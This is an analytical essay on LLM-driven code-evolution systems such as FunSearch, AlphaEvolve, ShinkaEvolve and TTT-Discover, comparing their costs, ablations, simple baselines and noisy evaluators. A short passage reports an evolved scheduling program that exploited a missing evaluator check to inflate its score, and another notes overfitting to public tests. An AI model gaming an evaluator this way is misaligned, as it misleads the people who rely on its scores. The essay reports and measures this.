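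*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes runs of a system called TTT-Discover, each with 50 training steps of 512 candidates, or 25,600 in all, generated by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A run costs around $500 on Tinker, a commercial training service, assuming an average of 3,000 tokens per prompt and 16,000 per answer. That is about 2 cents per candidate, 20 times X-evolve's price per call, mostly because each answer contains 16 times as much generated text. Most of that text is probably reasoning that comes before the code.

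The $500 covers only the model. On the mathematical problems, each candidate's code may run for up to ten minutes, so a run could use up to 4,270 evaluator-hours. At 4 cents per core-hour, the invented price from the previous section, that adds at most about $170 if each program keeps one core busy. At the same price, FunSearch's evaluation would cost about $310 and the 100,000-hour illustration for AlphaEvolve would cost $4,000. When the task is to write faster GPU code, the evaluator has to time every candidate on a GPU, which costs far more per hour than a core.

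*Evolving in Thought Space* (October 2026) divides the work between two models. A small model with 8 billion parameters proposes changes in words, and a much larger one, GLM-5.2, writes the program. Only the small model is trained. Each run has 30 updates, each with 8 parent programs and 16 attempts per parent, for a total of 3,840 candidates. This is less than a sixth of TTT-Discover's count, but each candidate requires a call to the large model as well as the small one.

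### The disclosures side by side

In the table, evaluator-hours marked "up to" are the number of candidates multiplied by the time limit, so the true figures are lower, possibly much lower.

| System | Candidates in one run | Evaluator-hours in one run | Money | Runs | Missing from the headline account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 2 million (admissible set) | 7,680 | $800–1,400, model and evaluators | 2 of 5 succeeded; 4 of 140 for the cap set | cost of the cap-set runs |
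| AlphaEvolve | "thousands", for no particular result | no total; 280 to 100,000 in the illustrations above | none | none for the discoveries | totals for every result |
| ShinkaEvolve | 150 (circle packing) | about 3, if every program ran for 75 seconds | none | none | cost and number of runs |
| ThetaEvolve | 33,280 or 51,200 (circle packing) | up to 650 or 1,000 | none; 22 GPU-hours for the speed test | 3 per version | evaluator time actually used |
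| X-evolve | up to 20,000 calls (cap set) | none | about $18, model only | 3 of 5 succeeded | number of evaluations in the cap-set runs |
| TTT-Discover | 25,600 | up to 4,270 (mathematics) | about $500, model only | best result for every task attempted | evaluator time actually used |

The candidate counts in the table seem to differ by a factor of more than 10,000 across systems. Evaluator-hours vary less if we leave out AlphaEvolve, and they rank the systems differently. For example, TTT-Discover has about an eightieth as many candidates as FunSearch, but its evaluators may use more than half as much time.

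### Why the totals do not compare

Even a complete table of this kind would be a poor guide to which system searches best. Xing and colleagues found that reports usually give the best of an unspecified number of runs. CodeEvolve, another open-source system, shows only its best result, and AlphaEvolve has a single number for circle packing. Such results show what a system can reach on a good run. Someone who can afford only one run needs to know the typical result, which can be much worse, as FunSearch's 136 failures on the cap set show.

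Prompts differ too. ShinkaEvolve's prompt for circle packing suggests `scipy.optimize`, a standard Python library for numerical optimisation, which does much of the work in a good packing program. OpenEvolve's prompt does not. Xing and colleagues used OpenEvolve's prompt in a simple search that always builds on the best program so far, and the model eventually found the library for itself. Given 512 calls and the same small model, this search and ShinkaEvolve reached almost the same average score, 0.9985 and 0.9986 of the published record. So the hint mainly changed when the good idea appeared, and that is exactly what a sample count measures. Part of ShinkaEvolve's 150 may be due to a line in the prompt, although it would take a controlled test to find out how much. (A later section covers reruns of ShinkaEvolve at equal budgets.)

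Some searches start from the results of earlier ones. ThetaEvolve set a record on a problem in mathematical analysis, the first autocorrelation inequality, where lower scores are better. It improved AlphaEvolve's solution from 1.503164 to 1.503133, but reached only 1.5068 when it started from a simpler program. A full sample count for the record would therefore include the candidates AlphaEvolve generated to reach 1.503164, and nobody outside DeepMind knows how many there were. TTT-Discover then beat the record, reaching 1.50287 without using an earlier solution. ShinkaEvolve got its programming-contest results by improving the best solutions of another system, ALE-Agent, and X-evolve's graph searches begin with a function that FunSearch discovered.

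A sample count also depends on the target score the developers choose. ThetaEvolve's three runs without training averaged 2.6354 on circle packing after 33,280 programs, slightly below AlphaEvolve's 2.6359. After 51,200 programs they averaged 2.63595, slightly above it. A difference of 0.0005 in the target therefore changes the count by up to 18,000 programs.

The units are also inconsistent. Sakana AI gives ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing figure as 150 samples in one place and 150 generations in another, which are the same if each generation produces one program. Zhai and colleagues write that FunSearch called its model about 2.5 million times on I(15,10). But the FunSearch plot counts programs, and FunSearch draws several programs from each prompt, so the number of calls must have been lower. *ThetaEvolve* gives the same scores for its trained 1.5-billion-parameter model in two tables, but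 one table lists 200 steps, which would be 102,400 programs, and the other lists 307,200 programs.

A call to one model can also involve far more computation than a call to another. Xing and colleagues therefore compare models by counting arithmetic operations. For each call, they multiply the number of active parameters by the number of tokens the model processes, excluding any part of the prompt reused from an earlier call. On this measure, a model with 14 billion parameters does 1.75 times as much computation as one with 8 billion on the same text. Developers who use closed commercial models cannot publish such a figure, because the providers don't disclose the number of parameters.

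Developers report almost none of their tuning. For a new problem, *ThetaEvolve* recommends doing a complete run without training, then using its scores to choose the settings for the training run. A user who follows this advice does both runs, but the sample count of the final result covers only one. AlphaEvolve's developers got better results for some matrix sizes by putting their own ideas into the starting program. Outside mathematicians suggested many of AlphaEvolve's problems and advised on how to formulate them. Davis points out that a system with so many settings may need an unknown amount of experience and experiment before it works well on a given problem, and that it isn't clear how well AlphaEvolve does without that experience and experiment.

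Davis also noticed that AlphaEvolve's developers had tried more than 50 mathematical problems but published the statements of only the 13 on which it set a new record. The candidates generated for the other problems also count towards the sampling volume. If "thousands" of candidates per run means 5,000, one run on each of 50 problems generates 250,000, or about 19,000 for each new record. Davis asked DeepMind to publish the human time, the number of attempts with different settings and the computing resources behind its results, for failures as well as successes.

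## What is lost when parts of the systems are removed

Sample counts can't show why one search needed more candidates than another. An ablation removes one part of a system and keeps everything else the same, so the drop in performance measures what that part contributed. The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve teams both ran ablations, and other researchers have since run them on similar systems.

### FunSearch with one part missing

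Romera-Paredes and colleagues built four reduced versions of FunSearch and ran each one five times on the admissible set I(15,10), with up to about 2.5 million programs per run.

| Version | Difference from the full system | Runs that found all 3,003 strings |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | none | 2 of 5 |
| One program per prompt | the model sees one earlier program instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| Single island | one population instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
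| No evolution | every prompt shows only the starting program | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | the model writes code that lists all the strings in order, instead of a function that rates one string | 0 of 5 |

The version of FunSearch without evolution is best-of-N sampling with N in the millions. Its failure is the developers' most direct evidence that volume alone was not enough with this model.

Five runs per version are too few to rank the versions by success rate. A reduced version that succeeded 40 percent of the time would still fail all five runs in about 8 percent of such experiments. If removing a part made no difference, and two of the ten runs in a comparison succeeded, both would come from the full system 22 percent of the time. Reliably telling a success rate of 40 percent from one of 20 percent takes about 80 runs of each version. Only one run in 35 found the 512-point cap set, so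 showing that a change had halved that rate would take about 1,600 runs of each version. On that problem, the team reports only that the version with one program per prompt did worse than the full system.

The average size of the largest set each run found is better evidence, because every run contributes a number instead of a yes or no. The full system had the highest average. Romera-Paredes and colleagues single out evolution and the skeleton as particularly critical. The single-island version still found large sets, perhaps because it kept the rule that groups programs with identical scores.

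The version without a skeleton keeps more human help than its name suggests. Fixed code still goes through the model's list and skips any string that would break the rules. The list also contains only symmetric building blocks, a restriction the team chose between runs after reading an earlier FunSearch program. They cut each 15-digit string into five triples and required that rotating the digits within any triple leave the set unchanged. There are 3,075,072 strings with ten nonzero digits but, by my count of the cases in the published skeleton, only 2,432 building blocks, each standing for up to 243 strings. Without the restriction, FunSearch solved the smaller case I(12,7) but not I(15,10), so the symmetry probably helped more on this problem than any of the parts in the table.

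### Random mutations instead of a language model

To find out whether the search needs a language model, the team replaced it with a program that changes code at random. The program inserts a new variable at a random place and assigns it the result of a randomly chosen operation, such as an addition, a remainder or a logarithm. It also deletes each existing operation with probability 0.1 and sometimes swaps an operation or one of its inputs. The team kept the same skeleton, scoring and rules for choosing parents. Of the developers' experiments, this one comes closest to testing sampling volume without judgment about which changes to propose.

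The team let the random version generate more than 50 million programs, at least 20 times the number in a run with the language model, or four times if the 50 million is a total over all five runs. Even so, the largest set it found had at most 2,763 of the 3,003 strings in the full set, or 92 percent. The scores had levelled off by the end, so more programs of the same kind would probably have added little.

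In the earlier price comparison, a cheap proposer could make up for its weakness by generating $r$ times as many candidates. Here nobody can estimate $r$, because the random version never reached the target. One likely reason it failed is that a useful change to a priority function often needs several lines that work together. A language model can write all of them in one step, but a random change adds one operation at a time, and selection doesn't favor the first line if it doesn't raise the score.

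Random proposals were not cheap either. If each program took the 14 seconds implied by FunSearch's resource estimate, 50 million programs would use about 190,000 evaluator-hours. At the invented price of 4 cents per core-hour, with one core per evaluator, they would cost about $7,700, compared with $800 to $1,400 for a complete run with a language model. Random programs may run faster, but they would have to run more than five times as fast to bring the cost down to $1,400.

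The random version also did better than its developers expected, which they credit to the remaining parts of FunSearch, such as the skeleton and the evolutionary rules. Its proposer used no knowledge of programming or mathematics, but it got most of the way to the full set because people had reduced the problem to a short function and the search kept whatever raised the score. Some of the 92 percent requires no search, since the greedy skeleton builds a valid set from any priority function, including the constant one it starts with.

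The random version also benefited from human judgment. The team adjusted its list of operations so that it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Even with those programs as a guide, they kept finding missing operations that they had to add by hand. On a new problem, they would not have such programs to consult. A more sophisticated form of genetic programming, the older field that evolves programs without language models, might have done better, for example by reusing pieces of good programs.

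FunSearch seems to need both selection and a language model on this problem. Neither the version without evolution, which had no selection, nor the random version, which had no language model, found the full set, though each had millions of tries. The choice of language model mattered less, since even StarCoder's best sets improved the known bound.

### AlphaEvolve with one part missing

Novikov and colleagues ran their ablations on two problems. The first is finding faster algorithms for matrix multiplication, where the score depends on how many multiplications of single numbers an algorithm needs. The second is the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known answer in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

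On both problems, they tested a version without evolution, which keeps giving the model the same initial program, and a version without context, which leaves the explanatory material out of the prompt. On matrix multiplication alone, they also tested turning off meta-prompts, letting the model rewrite only the loss function instead of the whole file, and using a single small model. Meta-prompts are instructions that the model writes for itself, and AlphaEvolve evolves them in a separate database.

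AlphaEvolve's ablation results are curves, each averaged over several targets and three runs. Novikov and colleagues conclude that every part brings a significant improvement, but they report no statistical test and used even fewer runs than FunSearch's five. The horizontal axis shows what fraction of an undisclosed compute budget has been used. Because these ablations hold compute equal, rather than the number of programs as FunSearch's do, two versions at the same point on the axis may have tried different numbers of candidates.

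Even if the size of the budget is unknown, curves of this kind can show how much compute a part saves. If the full system reaches a reduced version's final score with a quarter of the budget, the missing part cuts the compute needed for that score by a factor of four. The factor may be larger for higher scores, and a reduced version whose curve has gone flat may never reach them. Novikov and colleagues do not report such factors.

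The two ablations seem to point in opposite directions, since FunSearch did worse when the model had to write more of the program and AlphaEvolve did worse when it was allowed to write less. The quality of the fixed code probably explains part of the difference. FunSearch's greedy builder could produce a full set once it had the right priorities. AlphaEvolve's improved program for matrix multiplication changed much more than the loss function, and a search limited to that function can't make the other changes. AlphaEvolve's stronger models may also make fewer mistakes when they edit a long file. Neither ablation separates these explanations, because the problem and the models both changed between the two systems.

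Part of the effect of context comes from the human advice it includes. For example, the prompt for the matrix problem asks for solutions with entries close to whole numbers, because the evaluator rounds each entry to the nearest whole or half number before checking the algorithm. According to *ThetaEvolve*, later work with AlphaEvolve showed that advice in the prompt can change the final result considerably.

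Meta-prompts helped in an ablation on matrix multiplication, but ThetaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles without them, and OpenEvolve doesn't use them either. An ablation on one problem therefore reveals little about how much a component matters on another.

Georgiev and colleagues later varied the sampling volume instead of removing a part. They ran AlphaEvolve with different numbers of parallel threads, each making its own calls to the model. With more threads, AlphaEvolve found good constructions sooner but used more compute in total. When the model writes several candidates at the same time, it can't use the score of one to improve another, which may be why the extra calls were less productive.

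### Good programs or their scores

Evolution uses scores to choose which earlier programs go into the prompt, and the scores usually appear beside those programs. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) separated the two effects on five tasks, using AlphaEvolve's design with small OpenAI models. One version chose the best programs as usual but hid their scores from the model. Another showed the scores but picked the earlier programs at random.

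| Task (higher is better) | Standard | Scores hidden | Programs picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Hexagon packing | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Finding formulas that fit data | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Solving differential equations | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Efficient convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Hiding the scores lowered the result by less than 3 percent on four tasks and raised it slightly on the fifth. Picking programs at random lowered it by between 9 and 46 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model improves by imitating patterns in good programs and makes little use of the numbers. The table gives one figure per case, with no measure of spread, so the small differences may be noise, but the large ones are all decreases.

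Much of the judgment in these systems comes from a simple written rule to prefer programs with high scores. The model doesn't have to work out which of its earlier attempts were good, because the rule has already removed most of the bad ones. This is consistent with FunSearch's prompts, which show the model the order of two programs but not their scores.

### Limits of removing one part at a time

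An ablation compares a system with a version that has a part removed, so it can show that the part matters inside that system. A simpler method might still do as well with the same budget. For example, FunSearch's version without evolution samples from a prompt designed for evolution, and a prompt written for plain sampling might produce better programs. Outside researchers have tested simpler methods directly, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reports that at least one of two such methods matched or beat a purpose-built system in every setting.

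The losses from separate ablations can't be added together. Removing evolution also makes islands and the second program in the prompt useless, so the resulting loss includes the loss from removing those parts. If two parts do the same job, removing either one may reduce performance only a little, although removing both would reduce it a lot.

A final score also doesn't show how a search used its candidates. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks, with 100 steps in each run. The typical winning program was six changes away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest problems. Most of the budget went to branches that did not lead to the winner, though some of those programs may have helped by appearing in prompts. About 30 percent of the lines the models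 added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. Some of the sampling therefore repeated old work, and an ablation would reveal this only if it removed the cause of the repetition.

The score may not measure what the user wants. On the contest problems, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs on private tests that the search had never used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems scored for them, so their programs improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610 even though its public score improved. In an ablation that used only the public score, both would have counted as progress.

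## Comparisons with plain sampling at the same budget

Ablations don't show whether a simpler method, with its own prompt and the same money, would do as well as the full system. Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Part of the work was done during an internship at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve's lead author, Robert Lange, helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs. Careless setup is therefore unlikely to explain ShinkaEvolve's poor results in these tests.

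### Two baselines that never select by score

The simpler baseline is independent sampling, with 2,000 programs per problem. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without an error, and adds them and their results to the prompt for the next 20. After ten generations it starts again from nothing. Six such trials give 1,200 programs.

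Neither baseline uses scores to choose which programs to build on. A bad program that runs is as likely to enter the next prompt as a good one, although the attached results show the model which is better. This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where picking earlier programs at random lowered the results by 9 to 46 percent. One possible reason is that sequential sampling restarts, so a trial that makes no progress wastes only part of the budget. Sequential sampling also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is probably stronger than the small OpenAI models that Jiang and colleagues used.

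### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

The nine problems come from AlphaEvolve's white paper. AlphaEvolve is closed, and *TurboEvolve* (2026), a paper on another code-evolution system, notes that no public version allows reruns at a matched cost. ShinkaEvolve therefore took its place.

Each method could spend $20 on model calls per problem. All of them used Gemini 2.5 models with at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning per call, and their prompts contained almost no expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve was not competitive at its default settings, so Gideoni, Risi and Gal adjusted some of those settings. Its $20 then paid for 500 to 800 generations. The same amount paid for roughly 1,300 to 1,600 programs from independent sampling, if its full run of 2,000 cost $25 to $30, as most full baseline runs did. Evaluation would have added little. Even if 1,500 programs all ran to the five-minute time limit,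 they would take 125 core-hours, or $5 at a hypothetical price of 4 cents per core-hour.

In the table, an arrow shows whether higher or lower is better, and AlphaEvolve's column gives the white paper's results.

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
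| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
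| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and tied it on two. Independent sampling beat it on two, tied it on two, and lost on five. Both baselines were also faster because their programs are easier to run in parallel. They took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

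Some of sequential sampling's wins over ShinkaEvolve mean little because both methods fell short of the record that stood before AlphaEvolve. This happened on the first autocorrelation inequality, on sums and differences of sets, and on the kissing number, where sequential sampling reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. If we count only results that beat the older record, AlphaEvolve has nine, ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling have four each, and independent sampling has two. Of the other three methods, only ShinkaEvolve beat the older record on the second autocorrelation inequality, and only sequential sampling beat it on the Heilbronn triangles. AlphaEvolve's nine records don't show that its search is better, because its budget is unknown and probably much larger.

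The number of problems on which simple baselines match or beat ShinkaEvolve has also changed between versions of the paper. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported eight of the same nine problems for random sampling. Another version with that title (2025) reported seven for the sequential baseline, and the current paper reports six.

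Each of these counts depends on a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how misleading single runs can be by running three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On Cloudcast, a task of planning cheap data transfers between cloud regions, EvoX had the worst average for a single run but the best result after 40. On circle packing, OpenEvolve averaged 2.547 in a single run, while its best of 40 runs reached 2.623. A second ShinkaEvolve run could have reversed several of the nine outcomes, in either direction.

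Long runs can also waste a budget. In the same experiments, AdaEvolve did best on one scheduling task with more runs of about 40 iterations each. ShinkaEvolve used its whole $20 budget on one run of 500 to 800 generations, whereas sequential sampling restarted after every 200 programs. Some of sequential sampling's success may therefore come from the restarts, which ShinkaEvolve could use too.

### Machine-learning competitions

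Gideoni, Risi and Gal also compared the baselines with AIDE, a code-evolution system built for competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants train models to make predictions from data. They used ten competitions from the MLE-bench benchmark. Each method used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had 24 hours per competition, one GPU and 12 processor cores.

| Result, out of ten competitions | AIDE | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
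|---|---|---|---|
| Matched or beat AIDE | – | 3 | 6 |
| At least the median human score | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| At least a bronze medal | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| At least a silver medal | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Gold medal | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Sequential sampling and AIDE did about equally well, and independent sampling did worse. Almost no program ran on the first try, because the data had quirks that the competition's description didn't mention. The baselines therefore needed an extra step in which the model read the error messages and repaired each program until it worked, so even a "plain" sampler needs feedback from the evaluator on these tasks. AIDE is simpler than some other code-evolution systems, so the result provides little evidence about the most elaborate ones.

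### Hints in the prompt

People helped ShinkaEvolve's published circle-packing run by supplying a starting program that puts the circles in rings and works out how large they can grow, and a prompt that describes good and bad packings. Gideoni, Risi and Gal varied both the program and the prompt, and ran each combination three times.

| Starting program | Prompt | Runs that reached 2.63598 |
|---|---|---|
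| Tiny circles in fixed positions | minimal | 3 of 3 |
| Circles in rings | minimal | 1 of 3 |
| Circles in rings | expert hints | 3 of 3 |

The hints raised the number of successful runs from one in three to all three, but only when the search began with the rings. A much cruder starting program did just as well without hints. The rings probably lead the search towards a local optimum, and the hints help it escape. The evidence is thin, since with three runs per group an advantage this large would occur by chance about one time in five even if the hints did nothing.

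The hints in ShinkaEvolve's prompt made the baselines worse, lowering independent sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni, Risi and Gal suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers watched it make mistakes and wrote the prompt to prevent them. Such warnings are of little use to a method that mostly makes other kinds of mistakes, and may distract the model.

Independent sampling did improve with a different hint, a function in the prompt that computes the best radii exactly for any given centres. With this hint, 1,000 samples were enough to reach 2.63598. The function removes the 26 radii from the search, as the linear program in *ExpEvolve* does, so this hint also changes the formulation.

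Hints matter more on some problems than on others. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, removed the starting program and the advice from their prompts. Their best score stayed the same on circle packing but became clearly worse on Erdős' minimum overlap.

### Changing the formulation

On one of the nine problems, a new formulation improved the bound far more than any search within the old one had. Gideoni, Risi and Gal chose the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$. Let $A(f)$ be the smallest distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. If $f$ is symmetric about zero and neither $f(0)$ nor $\hat f(0)$ is positive, the two distances can't both be very small, so there is a constant $C$ with

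$$A(f)\,A(\hat f) \ge C.$$

Nobody knows the largest $C$ for which this holds, but every suitable $f$ gives an upper bound on it. Mathematicians had built such functions from a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_n \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\,e^{-\pi x^2},$$

where $H_{4n}$ is a standard polynomial of degree $4n$, called a Hermite polynomial. A function of this form is its own Fourier transform, so the bound is simply $A(f)^2$. The older record used only the four terms $\alpha_0$ to $\alpha_3$, and so did AlphaEvolve, which lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The requirement that $f(0) = 0$ fixes one coefficient, so the search has to find just three numbers. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines also reached 0.3521, which suggests that four terms can't do much better.

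Gideoni, Risi and Gal allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid rounding errors. The usual version of $H_n$ has a leading coefficient of $2^n$, which is about 270 million for the eighth term, of degree 28. With this formulation and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. This improvement of 0.0039 is about 20 times AlphaEvolve's gain with four terms.

The study also tested more restrictive versions of three problems. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods reached 2.514 on circle packing, compared with about 2.636 normally. When functions could have only ten steps, every method reached 0.3824 on Erdős' minimum overlap, while on the second autocorrelation inequality ShinkaEvolve reached 0.868 and the baselines 0.867. In each case the formulation limited the result, and the choice of search method made almost no difference.

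Gideoni, Risi and Gal conclude that the main challenge in finding better bounds is designing a good search space, and that experts do this design, not the search. The experiments support this for problems where every method reaches the same limit, but they don't show that all problems are like that. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the three methods ended between 1.519 and 1.535, while TTT-Discover reached 1.50287 in a run that costs about $500, so a better or longer search could clearly still improve on their results.

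### Lucky candidates and noisy evaluators

A packing gets the same score every time, but some evaluators give the same candidate a different score each time they test it. This happens in the design of agents for competition mathematics, where each candidate is a short program that decides how to use a language model on a question, for instance by asking it several times and comparing the answers. The evaluator measures how many questions the agent gets right, which varies because the model's answers vary.

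Gideoni, Risi and Gal compared ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS and independent sampling on this task. The search tested every agent three times on each of the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the final test used AIME 2025. Independent sampling evaluated 50 agents, ShinkaEvolve about 60 and ADAS up to 90. The comparison also included agents that a person can write in a minute, which ask the model five or ten times and return the most common answer.

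Every agent found by a search, including those found by independent sampling, fell in accuracy by more than 10 percent between the search and the final test. The majority votes fell by only about 5 percent, and that drop probably occurred because the 2025 questions are harder. On the final test, the majority votes beat all the automatically designed agents.

We should expect the extra drop when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. Gideoni, Risi and Gal estimate that an agent would need more than 60 passes through the questions to bring the standard deviation of its accuracy down to 0.5 points. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passes, so with three passes it is about $0.5 \times \sqrt{60/3} \approx 2.2$ points. The best of 50 normal draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so if all 50 agents were equally good,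 the winner would look about five points better than it is.

If the agents do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, both follow a normal distribution, and $m_N$ is the average best of $N$ standard draws. The winner's measured lead over the average agent is then $m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and its real lead is

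$$m_N\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

The table compares four ways to allocate an evaluation budget, with $\tau$ set to an invented value of two points. One pass means testing one agent once on all 30 questions.

| Search | Passes in total | Winner's real lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, 3 passes each | 150 | 3.0 |
| 50 agents, 3 passes each, then 60 more for the best five | 450 | about 4.0 |
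| 50 agents, 60 passes each | 3,000 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 agents, 3 passes each | 15,000 | 4.9 |

Re-testing the best five agents gains about one point for 300 extra passes, while testing a hundred times as many agents gains less than two points for almost 15,000. Testing that many agents also makes the winner's measured lead overstate its real lead by about six points. Evaluating one agent typically costs between $1 and $10, so the extra passes are expensive.

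Gideoni, Risi and Gal tried a similar cascade with independent sampling, testing every agent on a small set of questions and re-testing the promising ones on a larger set. This selected a better agent, which did about as well on the 2025 questions as a majority vote over ten answers. When they re-tested the original agents from ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling ten times each, the two did about equally well, with a 49 percent chance that ShinkaEvolve's would do better.

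Re-testing doesn't help when the evaluator makes the same mistake every time. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, AdaEvolve's best program for transaction scheduling scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. It scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, and the evaluator never checked that the schedule was complete. AdaEvolve's average score for a single run was 4,766, and its best score across 40 runs was 21,277, so the larger search mainly found a way to exploit the missing check.

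### Counting tokens instead of programs

A comparison at the same budget can still be unfair if the budget is measured in programs rather than tokens. Oved and colleagues counted the tokens used by the same three evolutionary systems and by independent sampling. Evolutionary prompts are long because they include earlier programs, so one proposal used on average 5.7 times as many tokens as one independent sample. An experiment that allows both sides the same number of programs therefore gives independent sampling about a sixth of the compute.

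The next table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling with the same number of tokens. Oved and colleagues first removed programs that exploited the evaluator. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems, and a dash means they did not run the combination. PRISM is a scheduling task for servers that run language models.

| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
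|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

With gpt-5-mini, evolution was ahead by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and the other three were all on the Heilbronn triangles. Oved and colleagues think evolution helps on this problem because one can keep improving a good arrangement for a long time. This fits the results of Gideoni, Risi and Gal, where independent sampling did worse than ShinkaEvolve on the Heilbronn triangles and sequential sampling did better. The advantage of evolution also depends on the model. On Cloudcast, it was almost zero with gpt-5-mini and more than 50 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

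Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an accounting artifact, but accounting plays a smaller role in their own results. With equal numbers of programs, evolution was already within 5 percent of sampling in 11 of the 15 comparisons after they removed the exploits. Giving sampling about six times as many attempts only reduced evolution's average lead from 9 to 7 percent. The last doubling of sampling attempts added nothing on circle packing and 1.4 percent on the Heilbronn triangles, while evolution's scores were still rising, so a longer comparison would probably favour evolution.

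A few percent can also separate a record from an ordinary result. On circle packing, a 4 percent lead for a search that reaches about 2.636 puts independent sampling near 2.53, far below the 2.634 that people had reached before AlphaEvolve. Independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632, so these comparisons again depend heavily on the model.

### Hill-climbing as the simple method

Beck and colleagues, at Oracle, agree with Gideoni, Risi and Gal that elaborate systems are unnecessary, but they favor a different simple method. Their method, Hill Sampling, asks the model for 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, replaces that program with the best edit if the edit scores at least as well, and repeats. Unlike both of Gideoni's baselines, it always builds on the highest-scoring program.

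One study ran Hill Sampling and independent sampling of edits to the starting program on three problems, with three runs each and the same number of model calls. On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. On Erdős' minimum overlap, independent sampling had a high average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best result. On sums and differences of sets, the methods did about equally well. Hill Sampling set its packing record, 2.635983, with 7,168 programs, generated in 14 rounds of 512 calls to an open model with 20 billion parameters. This took less than five hours on eight GPUs. Hill Sampling also beat AlphaEvolve's published result on Erdős' minimum overlap, after 35,840 programs.

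Beck and colleagues write that Gideoni's baselines are worse on these three problems. On the sets problem, they are worse only than AlphaEvolve. The baselines scored 1.1237 and 1.1178, higher than Hill Sampling's best of 1.1095. ShinkaEvolve also ended at 1.1095, as did OpenEvolve in a partial test by Gideoni, Risi and Gal. This value looks like a local optimum, because all three searches favour high scores and stopped there, while the two baselines, which ignore scores, exceeded it. However, the models differed, and independent sampling in the Oracle experiments also got no higher than 1.1095.

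*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, also uses hill-climbing as its reference method. It compared 30 sets of search rules on three mathematical problems with four open models, using more than 3.1 million model calls. Every set of rules had the same number of calls for a given problem and model. None was reliably better than hill-climbing, which always rewrites the best program so far. The strongest set rewrote the best program 80 percent of the time and otherwise picked a random earlier one. Its lead over hill-climbing had a p-value of 0.023, which rose to 0.68 after correction for testing 30 sets of rules. The full OpenEvolve rules ranked last.

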